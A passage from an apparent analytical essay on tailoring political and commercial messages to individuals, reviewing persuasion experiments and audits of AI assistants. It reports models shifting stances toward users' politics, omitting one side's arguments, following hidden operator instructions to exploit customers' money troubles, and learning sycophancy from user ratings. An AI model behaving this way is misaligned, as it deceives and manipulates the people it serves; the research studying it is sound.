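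This shows a limit of the endorsement test. Carla approved of the selection after seeing all six arguments, but nobody had told her about the lorries. She might have thought them more important than the effect on her shop. Her approval covers only the arguments she knew about, and the campaign's targeting made her less likely to hear a new one.

Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues argue in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* that complaints about advertising often come from people who aren't themselves at risk. A financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report a fashion advertisement that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies. If the advertiser shows these only to likely victims, the adviser and the teacher never see them. An advertisement that its recipients approve of can also harm other people. A car advertisement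 with a sexist stereotype could be shown only to people who agree with the stereotype. None of them would complain, but it could still harm women who never saw it.

*Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues that people who can't compare experiences may also struggle to recognise a new kind of harm. People who get no message have no selection of messages to endorse. Campaigns save money by ignoring those they don't expect to vote, and according to research described in Boston Review, get-out-the-vote operations bring "more rich, white, educated, churchgoing citizens to the polls."

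### Canvassers, leaflets and comparing notes

An obvious reply is that politicians have always told different people different things. Canvassers talk about schools to parents and pensions to the retired, and parties print separate leaflets for farmers and students. In ancient Rome, Quintus Cicero advised his brother Marcus to do much the same. McArdle, writing for the Potomac Institute, suggests that this arguably made Roman politics more democratic, because Marcus wasn't a member of the nobility. She is more worried about the modern version. In her example, a woman in South Carolina visits a Republican website and sees headlines about gun rights and opposition to abortion, but a woman in Manhattan who visits the same site doesn't.

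The Manhattan voter has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. When a canvasser talks to her, she knows the message is addressed to her, but a web page looks like something everyone can see. A chatbot is between the two, since users know it is answering them but may assume that anyone who asked would get much the same answer.

Another reply is that people compare what they have been told. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues themselves warn against exaggerating the danger, partly because voters still get general political news from other sources. The reply is strong for a national election, where reporters and rival parties look for contradictions. It is weaker for a local vote on a congestion charge, and weaker still if residents ask a chatbot instead of reading the local paper. For that to happen here, Carla and someone from the estate would have to meet, discuss the charge and notice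 that they had heard different arguments.

A shared debate also has a drawback: mass campaigns concentrate on a few issues, so voters with other concerns may lose interest. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues give the example of a 20-year-old with no interest in politics who sees an advertisement about university funding and looks up the party behind it. Without targeting, she might not have heard from the party at all.

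Kreiss (2017) argues in *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion* that the critics measure campaigns against an idealised democracy in which informed citizens deliberate about the common good. He thinks real voters mostly follow their party and social group. Campaigns find it hard to identify people they could persuade, so they often use targeting to get known supporters to donate, volunteer and vote. One of Hillary Clinton's 2016 advertisements, for example, read "I'm a Hillary Voter". Kreiss thinks targeting at its best helps opposing groups organise for the conflicts that democracy involves.

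This is a good defence of messages that rally supporters. It works less well for Carla, who asked the chatbot about the charge because she wanted arguments. Kreiss also concedes that nobody outside the campaigns can know the full range of targeted advertisements, so his account of typical ones is based on the examples researchers managed to collect.

### What each position implies for the rules

None of these positions supports relying only on checks for truth and balance. The hidden-influence view comes closest, because a notice of selection in each message would probably deal with Carla's complaint, if she has one. Ana would also need to know what the operator had left out. Susser and colleagues recommend judging the sender's practice instead of proving that it manipulated a particular person. An inspector would ask whether the sender tried to conceal its influence, whether it meant to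 exploit weaknesses and how closely it targeted people. To find out, she would need to see the sender's instructions and design as well as its messages.

Disclosure to the recipient does less for the public. A notice on Carla's message doesn't tell anyone else on the estate what she has heard. Milano and colleagues argue that explaining to people why they see an advertisement can't show them what they are missing. They also say that having to be vigilant takes away some of the convenience of targeting. They would give consumers an active part in monitoring advertisements.

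The hidden-influence view gives only weak support to cross-user rules. It allows the campaign to give Carla and Ben different arguments if the campaign is open about tailoring them. If the campaign secretly slants its answers, the influence is just as hidden when everyone gets the same answer. On the structural view, a cross-user rule is worth having if tailoring adds much to the sender's power. But the rule leaves the rest of that power in place, so the public would still need a way to hold the sender to account.

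The shared-debate argument gives the strongest support to rules that compare messages across users, though it doesn't require everyone to get the same message. People who might object to an argument need a chance to see it and reply where others will hear them. A public archive can let them see arguments made in advertisements. For private answers, a rule could require a link to all the main arguments under every answer about the charge. People on the estate would then see the claim about cleaner air and could bring up the lorries before the vote.

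## How much fitting the message to the person adds to persuasion

How much a cross-user rule would achieve depends partly on how much tailoring adds to a sender's power to persuade. In the congestion-charge example, tailoring raised the operator's gain from 1.5 points to 5, but those numbers were invented. Results from experiments on real people range from a gain of 70% to no gain, and in a few experiments tailoring backfired.

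One reason is that researchers use "personalization" for three different activities. A sender can choose among existing messages, as the operator does when it picks two arguments out of six. It can write a new message to fit a profile, changing the wording, tone, examples and sometimes the arguments. Or it can adapt during a conversation as the person responds. Only the first activity involves selection alone. If a newly written message works better than a generic one, the cause may be the argument or the phrasing, and an inspector can at least read the phrasing.

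### Choosing among existing messages

Ben Tappin and four colleagues published the clearest test of choosing messages to fit the person in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about either an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, or universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. A control group got only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a statistical model to predict which advertisement would work best on which people. In a second round, with over 5,000 participants, they showed each person the advertisement that had done best overall, one picked at random, or the one the model picked for that person.

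Choosing each person's advertisement by a single attribute, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Microtargeting with as many as four attributes was no more effective than using one.

This is the right comparison for judging a cross-user rule because a sender who had to treat everyone alike would send its best single message, not a random one. In the congestion example, a 70% gain would turn 1.5 points into about 2.6, slightly less than the 2.75 points the operator gained when it guessed correctly 75% of the time whether a resident was like Ana or like Ben.

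The gain also depended heavily on the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that in Tappin's data both random and optimized advertisements shifted opinion on UBI, but only targeted ones clearly shifted opinion on immigration. That makes sense if people weigh the arguments about UBI in much the same way, since one message is then best for nearly everybody. The gain was smaller in another of Tappin's experiments, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

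David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, points out that campaigns also struggle to learn which message suits whom. They rarely find out how someone voted, whereas a shop can see whether a customer bought the product. A chatbot operator may learn this more easily, because users often say whether an argument convinced them, and developers already train models on user feedback.

Health researchers have tested choosing messages to fit each person for longer, since their letters drew on prewritten paragraphs. In 2007 Noar, Benac and Harris pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials, with about 58,000 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.074 between getting tailored material and changing one's behaviour. If half of all participants changed, that would mean roughly 54% of those who got tailored material and 46% of the rest. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*,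 cite the review as evidence that tailoring helps to change health behaviour. A 2010 review by Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi covered 88 computer-tailored programmes on smoking, exercise, diet and mammograms, and found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people vary on the outcome.

These effects are small, but they are effects on behavior, which is harder to change than questionnaire answers. They don't transfer directly to politics. The size of the effect in Noar's review depended on what the comparison group received, and tailored letters often told readers something new about their own risks. Most readers also wanted to be healthier, whereas Ana may not want to support the charge.

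### Writing a new message for each profile

Language models made it cheap to write a separate message for each person, and the first results were worrying. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to match people's personality or ideology. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people found the matched messages more persuasive than unmatched ones, and the messages also influenced how much they were willing to pay or donate. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) that political advertisements matched to personality were more persuasive than nonpersonalized ones, and showed that software could generate and check such advertisements on a large scale.

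Later that year, a larger experiment found no such advantage. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a message for each person on the spot, using their demographic and political details. Among 8,587 participants, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that tailoring may not be very effective, or that GPT-4 may have been bad at it, since language models don't reliably reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups.

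*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result from experiments with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, either in a generic message or in one based on the person's answers to a questionnaire. Most versions moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message had no clear advantage, although the experiments could have detected a difference of 1.5 to 2 points.

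They also had a model summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence. The main arguments of the generic and tailored messages largely overlapped, so GPT-4 had mostly put the same case in different words. This makes the study a fair test of tailored wording, but it provides little evidence about an operator who sends Ana and Ben different arguments.

More recent results are mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six appeals for cancer charities and let them keep or donate a ten-cent bonus. People or GPT-4.5 wrote the appeals, either for a general audience or for one of 24 groups defined by age, sex, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw some generic appeals, some written for their own group and some for a very different group. For example, a religious, right-leaning older man might see an appeal written for secular,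 left-leaning young women.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, matched appeals raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 people, matched appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1% and mismatched ones 11.0%. But people in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's matched appeals no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), and its mismatched appeals less persuasive (4.55). In that experiment, a sender who had to guess the profile would have risked lower ratings for no gain, but could have raised donations with almost nothing to lose.

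In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran real advertisements on Meta's platforms in Britain for a newspaper article. Language models wrote one version of the advertisement for a general audience and three for each target group. Of those three, one matched the group's tone, one added themes that might appeal to it, and one emphasized details already in the article. The table gives the share of people reached who liked, shared, saved or commented on each version.

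| Audience | General version | Matched tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 and over | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

No kind of tailoring reliably raised engagement, and matching the tone reduced it among older adults. The version with selected details, which is closest to the operator's choice of arguments, did about as well as the general version in every group except women, and the difference among women wasn't statistically reliable. A serious weakness of the test is that Meta's software decided which people within each audience saw an advertisement, so the groups that saw different versions may not have been alike.

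Tailoring can also make a message worse. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment in which replies that a model had fitted to hateful posts increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting. In their own study of replies to toxic Reddit comments, people found some replies that drew on the conversation and the user's past comments more persuasive than a generic reply, but several other ways of using context produced worse replies.

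### Adapting during a conversation

Hackenburg suspected that a profile might be more useful in a longer exchange, where a model has more chances to draw on it. A result from Salvi and colleagues (2025) seemed to support this. They had 900 people debate online, either with another person or with GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time. Without the facts, its lead over humans was too small to rule out chance. But both results compare GPT-4 with people, so neither directly measures how much the facts helped it. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) report in *Personalized to Persuade* that personalization in these debates worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones.

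The largest test found a much smaller effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. They tried three ways of using personal information: giving the model the person's initial opinion and her explanation of it, training models on conversations that included such information and nine further facts, and having a second model score possible replies and send the one it predicted would persuade that person most.

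Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. By comparison, telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so the gain from personalization was roughly what one or two more claims about the issue would predict.

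The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An inspector can check the claims in a single message, so rules on single messages at least partly address a larger source of persuasive power than tailoring.

Still, the 0.43 points measure only the effect of adding extra personal information. Models without it could also tailor their replies to what people wrote, since a profile includes whatever the sender learns from the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, though a conversation also has room for more arguments. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversations limited to six turns.

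Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the scoring method without personal data. At each turn, the second model compared at least 12 candidate replies and picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive, given the conversation so far. This added 2.3 points for two open models and about 0.6 for the leading companies' models. The experiment can't separate gains from replies that suited the particular person from gains from replies that would have persuaded anyone.

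Two experiments from 2026 kept the arguments the same and varied how the chatbot related them to the person. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The chatbot defended a ranking the researchers had assigned, using the same evidence in the same order with everyone. For half the participants, each reply tied the argument to a fact about their lives or values, such as their income or age. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Matching the chatbot's style to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

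That is a big difference for a change of emphasis, but not all of it was movement towards the chatbot's ranking. On a scale where swapping two neighbouring shares counts as 2, personalization increased the total change by 0.70 and movement towards the chatbot's ranking by 0.50. It had no detectable effect on how much people's stated willingness to invest changed. People noticed the personalization and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the chatbot as more trustworthy or its advice as more correct.

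Yazan and colleagues found the opposite. They told 407 British participants about a fictional flood barrier and an expert recommendation to budget for its risks. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. In a neutral tone, explaining the arguments through analogies to the person's job or hobbies reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than explaining them without the analogies. Using a warm tone with the analogies removed most of that difference. Neither the analogies nor the tone affected decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

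The difference may depend on whether the personal facts matter to the decision. An investor's age affects how long she can wait for a return, but a gardener's hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments. If relevance explains the difference, the operator's use of Ana's asthma is more like the investment experiment, because people with asthma have good reason to care about air quality.

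Remembering someone doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more influential either. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the chatbot used a summary of earlier conversations, a summary of a long questionnaire, or no stored information. On the first day, both personalized groups said they were less inclined to follow its advice than the control group. The questionnaire group later partly caught up. Neither kind of personalization made people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions from it. However, on the first day there were no earlier conversations to summarize, so that chatbot's instructions to personalize may explain its poor start. The experiment also tested advice in general, not attempts to win people over to one side.

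### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Researchers arranged all the conversations on political issues described so far. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to argue its case. They gave 3,160 people an assistant to use for four weeks, then instructed some of the assistants to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI) for another eight weeks.

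The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 SD, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. For a proposed universal basic income (UBI) of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign's effect was equivalent to about 1 percentage point of support, and the open conversation's to about 21. The assistant rarely had a natural opportunity to bring up UBI. After five weeks it had mentioned UBI to only a third of its users, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the assistants in all groups. Even so, 40% of the users never saw UBI mentioned. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it averaged about 0.057 SD among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

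This is good evidence that a chatbot has trouble slipping politics into conversations about other things. Velez and colleagues didn't compare tailored arguments with untailored ones, so the study doesn't show how much tailoring adds. The finding also applies less to Ana, who asks about the charge herself. In a side experiment closer to her situation, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave either a balanced or a favourable view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 SD more, and 0.101 SD of this remained three weeks later.

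### Why the results differ

How much tailoring appears to add depends largely on the message researchers compare it with. In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, matched appeals did better than mismatched ones, but generic appeals did as well as matched ones. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every persuasive conversation was personalized and personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. When Lin's team added a group without personalization in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference.

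Fitting the message to the person may also add little in a long conversation, because a generic one can already cover most of the arguments that would appeal to either Ana or Ben. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, one version of GPT-4o, told to use facts and evidence, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The operator in the congestion example has room for only two arguments, so it matters more which ones it chooses for each person.

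Another possible reason is that the profiles were thin. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to age or sex shouldn't help if people don't care much about those traits, and that personality or moral values would work better. Hackenburg doubts that more intimate data would add much when basic facts add nothing. His later study gives him some support, because several of its models had each person's own explanation of their opinion, which is much more informative than their age. But none of these experiments gave a model what an assistant might learn from years of conversations about someone's health, money and family.

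Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Matz's and Simchon's positive results rested largely on people's judgments of how persuasive a message was. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such judgments may overstate real persuasion. When El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 200 people from each of their target groups, older adults thought the version with a matched tone would appeal most to people like them, but that version reduced engagement among older adults on Meta. Ratings can also miss an effect, as when Rahman and colleagues' participants changed their rankings without thinking any better of the chatbot.

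### What a small average leaves open

An effect of 0.43 points can still matter in a close vote. Velez and colleagues' open conversation moved opinion by about 12% of the scale and support for the $1,500 payment by 21 percentage points. If that ratio held, Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points of opinion would become about 0.7 percentage points of the vote. In a city with 100,000 voters, that is about 700 people, enough to reverse a result decided by fewer than 1,400 votes.

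But the operator would have to get every voter to discuss the charge with its chatbot for several minutes. By the same arithmetic, those conversations would win over more than 14,000 people even without extra personal data. Someone worried about the operator's total power should worry first about its access to so many voters and its freedom to argue for one side.

The average also doesn't show how the effect varies between people. Tailoring might add 0.43 points for everyone, or 4.3 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest. It might also add 3 points for half the audience and subtract 2 points for the other half, for an average gain of half a point. A sender that could tell the two halves apart would tailor only for the first half and gain 1.5 points on average across the whole audience.

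There is little evidence on which of these is closest to the truth. Argyle and colleagues compared people with different initial opinions and generally found no significant difference between the generic and tailored messages within any group. Salvi's result for weak opinions and El Fraihi's for older adults suggest that the effect varies between groups. Experiments large enough to measure a small average effect accurately are often too small to measure the effect in each subgroup.

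The complaint that citizens no longer hear the same debate applies even if tailoring messages has only a small effect on opinion. Residents of the estate on the ring road lose the chance to reply to the claim about cleaner air, whether or not Carla finds it more persuasive than a generic claim.

### The missing experiment

Most of these experiments let the sender argue for one side without restriction, then measured how much tailoring added to the persuasive effect. The dispute over per-output rules is about a sender who must be truthful and balanced. Such a rule removes much of the power of a one-sided message, so choosing who gets which balanced message could account for a larger share of the remaining effect. In the congestion example, that choice accounts for most of the remaining effect. Tappin's experiment isolated the choice between messages, but those messages were advertisements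 for one side.

A direct test would use a fixed pool of arguments that fact-checkers had verified. Every message would contain one argument for a policy and one against, in the same format, and no model would rewrite them. As in Tappin's experiment, researchers would use a first group of participants to learn which arguments work on which people. They would then randomly assign new participants to different ways of selecting the arguments. The last column shows what would happen if half the new participants were like Ana and half like Ben, and the researchers predicted every effect correctly.

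| Selection policy | What each participant reads | Average change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored in favour | The pair that should raise her support most | +5 |
| Shuffled | A pair chosen in this way for a random participant | +0.5 |
| Same for everyone | The single pair that should raise average support most | +1.5 |
| Tailored against | The pair that should lower her support most | −4 |
| Full list | All the arguments | +1 |

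The group tailored in favour and the shuffled group would read the same messages in the same proportions, so comparing them would isolate the effect of matching messages to people. Comparing the group tailored in favour with the group that all read the same pair would show how much influence the sender would lose under the simplest cross-user rule. The full list would show how far each policy moved people from the opinion they would have reached after reading everything.

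The experiment would have to be large. Suppose participants' final opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,600 people per group if the difference were 2 points and about 34,000 if it were 0.43 points. If the predictions were perfect, detecting the table's 4.5-point gap between the group tailored in favour and the shuffled group would take about 310 people per group. Real predictions would be less accurate, so the gap would probably be smaller.

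Researchers could also tell half the participants that the system had picked the arguments for them, to see whether knowing this helps them resist the effect. They could compare a pool of six arguments with a pool of sixty, which would give the system more to choose from.

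## Whether AI systems already choose content by user

The operator in the congestion-charge example matches arguments to people on purpose. An AI system might do the same without being told to, if its training rewarded answers that suit the person asking. Researchers look for this with counterfactual pairs, which are two prompts that ask the same question and differ only in what the user has revealed about themselves.

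A system may take one side with Ana and the other with Ben, or tell them conflicting facts. A per-output rule can address both problems by requiring the system to tell the truth and not take sides. But a system may also give both users true and balanced answers built from different arguments. Each answer would then satisfy the per-output rule, so only a cross-user rule could address the difference. There is much less evidence about this case than about changes of stance.

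### Six assistants and a question about abortion

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the scripted users had a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk over seven messages. For abortion, the five identities ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal to take a position.

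| System | Answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average position across the identities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude | 92% | Moderate when it answered |
| Gemma | 100% | None |

GPT answered nearly everyone and shifted towards the user's views. Its answers to liberals were that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives averaged near the middle of the scale. DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok also shifted towards the user's views, but each took a position in fewer than 200 answers. On abortion, only GPT's pattern held when Timoneda assumed that every refusal would have been an answer at whichever end of the scale most weakened the result.

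Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. A rule applied to each answer separately might well allow both a neutral summary and a moderate opinion. Every answer could then pass, and the difference would show up only when answers to different groups were compared.

DeepSeek often showed a leaning before the user asked for its view. Its replies to the user's last remark about abortion averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. When asked directly, it usually declined to take a side, so an inspector who read only those answers would have thought it more neutral than it was.

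On less contested topics, the systems behaved more alike. All six shifted towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on abortion wasn't because they couldn't adapt. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathized with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and firm believers nearly identical answers. Gemma kept close to the scientific consensus whenever it took a position, but it took one with sceptics only about half the time.

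Grok was the exception. Its answers on climate change were scored out of 10, where 10 is the scientific consensus. They averaged 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 for strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its replies to sceptics, Grok called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Those replies changed the factual claims as well as the stance, so a rule against false statements would catch them from the message alone.

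Timoneda concludes that an AI system's political behaviour is a set of policies about whom to answer, what to say and whether to engage, given the topic and what the system knows about the user. He writes this as π(e, s, τ | u, t), where e is engagement, s is stance, τ is whatever the reply conveys without stating a position, u is the user's political identity and t is the topic. This is very close to the selection policy π(m | p, q). A newspaper's editorial line is the special case in which the policy doesn't depend on u.

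An average score can hide such a policy, because a system that refuses everyone and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear can both average 5. Timoneda also had conversations with an older release, Grok 3, which moved towards both liberals and conservatives on abortion, whereas Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72.

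The study measured whether a system took a position and which one, but not which arguments it used. It also can't rule out that someone ordered the differences deliberately. Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell whether training, a hidden instruction or a filter produced an answer.

### How little the user has to reveal

A user's choice of words can change a model's answer even when the user doesn't state their politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with POLI-SHIFT, a set of questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one part, they asked the same question in two vocabularies, for instance using "undocumented migrants" and then "illegal immigrants". The change of words reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone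 can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. Some of these reversals may be responses to the question itself rather than to the user's apparent politics, because loaded terms can carry assumptions that neutral ones don't.

In another part, the wording stayed fixed and a short biography described the user. The open-weight models gave conservative and liberal users answers that were 0.83 to 1.48 points apart on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call the general pattern ideological mimicry. They measured whether the models' stance changed, not whether the models chose different arguments.

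Leaving the profile empty doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models questionnaires used to measure political bias. With no stated political identity for the asker, the models' answers to 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The second change was smaller, but the share also had less room to rise.

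Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models who was probably asking the questions. In 94% of replies, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic. For the most partisan questions, they answered 75% of the time that this person would want the Democratic answer. A model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, but telling the models outright that the asker was an academic hardly changed their answers, which is consistent with their having already assumed it. Audits of political bias therefore seem to measure partly how a model adapts its answers to the auditor.

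This complicates OpenAI's new standard for personalization, because the answer a user would have got without personalization may itself suit someone else. As with POLI-SHIFT's biographies, however, Törnberg and Schimmel's questions had fixed options, so the experiment measured only stance.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of a user's identity and stated opinions separately. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items, each written to contain evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing view. Some prompts labelled the user's political type, some included an opinionated paragraph from the user, and some did both. Either could shift a model's stance, but the models that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi-K2.5 moved a long way towards the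 views it associated with a label but away from opinions that users stated, so a test based only on stated opinions would have made it look hard to sway.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports a related effect, which is also evidence about stance. In its simulated debates, a left-wing user might defend a conservative position, or a right-wing user a progressive one. The user's politics still affected the model's response when the position was the same. However, the users gave different reasons for that position, so the models may have been responding to the reasons.

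### Which arguments reach whom

Fu and colleagues' audit came closer than the others to measuring which arguments a model chooses. Three language models judged the replies and flagged any that left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. They flagged 9% of replies when the model had no information about the user, 20% when it had a label, 28% when it had an opinion and 39% when it had both. What a user reveals can therefore change which facts and arguments she reads.

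A per-output rule requiring balance would reject a reply that leaves out one side, so these replies still aren't the pure case. The flag also misses the operator's method, because "Air and cameras" gives Ana an argument from each side and a judge looking for a missing side would pass it. The experiment also somewhat encouraged tailoring, since the prompts with a label told the model it was writing an analysis for this particular user.

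In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) chose questions with more than one correct answer. They first gave ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o, four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They entered these through either its memory feature or its custom instructions, a text box for information the user wants ChatGPT to have. They then asked the questions, which were about other subjects, in new conversations.

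When asked for three things that would improve America, ChatGPT suggested border security and term limits for Congress to a user whose custom instructions included Republican opinions, and electoral reform and clean energy to a user whose instructions included Democratic ones. When asked whether voter registration should be necessary, it said yes to everyone, but it described problems with the current system only to the Democratic users and to one who had revealed nothing. It took the same stance with each user but gave different supporting considerations, much as the operator does when it leaves out the cost for Ana.

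This is the closest any of these audits comes to the pure case, but it is weak evidence. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most questions only once in each set-up and didn't check the answers for accuracy. The lists can differ by chance alone. When they repeated a request for three news stories on another day, the same account got mostly different ones. They also measured the overlap in distinct words between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sets of Republican answers, one from memory and one from custom instructions, had an average overlap of 0.23, about the same as the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers produced in the same way. The themes do look partisan, but it would take many repetitions to show that the user's opinions caused them.

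*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in customer service. The researchers gave 15 models a hidden instruction to get a customer to choose a particular option, always the one the model wouldn't have recommended by itself. In its most basic form, the instruction didn't mention the customer's circumstances. In one exchange, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but with it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

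Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was extremely tight with otherwise identical customers who said it was not an issue. The basic instruction made the nine open-weight models use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure more often, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when money was tight. The corresponding difference was 6.7 points for customers who said they were too anxious to think straight. However, customers who said they understood little about the subject were slightly less exposed than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the operator's option.

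The company had told the models to sell, but not to use the customer's money troubles. The models added that part of the selection policy themselves. So if a congestion-charge operator told its chatbot only to favour the charge, the chatbot might still bring up Ana's asthma.

The study did find that the choice of arguments changed, but many of the arguments were bad. For example, being short of money is a reason to take the refund. An inspector can sometimes spot such arguments from one message. In one test, detectors trained to recognize exploitative sales pitches did so with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, compared with 50% for guessing.

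### How training can produce selection

Developers commonly train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Usually, paid raters rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model is trained to predict the rankings, and the first model is trained to write answers that the second scores highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the views in the prompt, so models become sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sycophancy is a form of selection by profile. A model that generally matches whoever is speaking sends Ana and Ben different messages, even if it has no file on either of them.

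A model usually has no information about the individual paid raters who judge its responses, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. A user's thumbs-up, by contrast, comes from the person the model has been talking to. OpenAI used such ratings in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and later said they might have contributed to the model's sycophancy.

An example shows why a small group of users can matter. Suppose a chatbot can answer either candidly or flatteringly. Most users approve of the candid answer 80% of the time and the flattering one 20% of the time. Among a susceptible 2% of users, the figures are 30% and 90%. Average approval is 79.0% if everyone gets the candid answer and 21.4% if everyone gets the flattering one. It rises to 80.2% if susceptible users get the flattering answer and everyone else gets the candid one. This gain is small, but it stays positive however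 few susceptible users there are, as long as the model can recognize them.

The same arithmetic applies when every message is true. If Ana rates answers higher when they mention air and Ben rates them higher when they mention schools, the policy with the highest ratings sends them different true arguments. But a system trained for approval would tend to confirm what Ana already thinks about the charge, while the operator wants to change her mind.

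### Learning to target 2% of users

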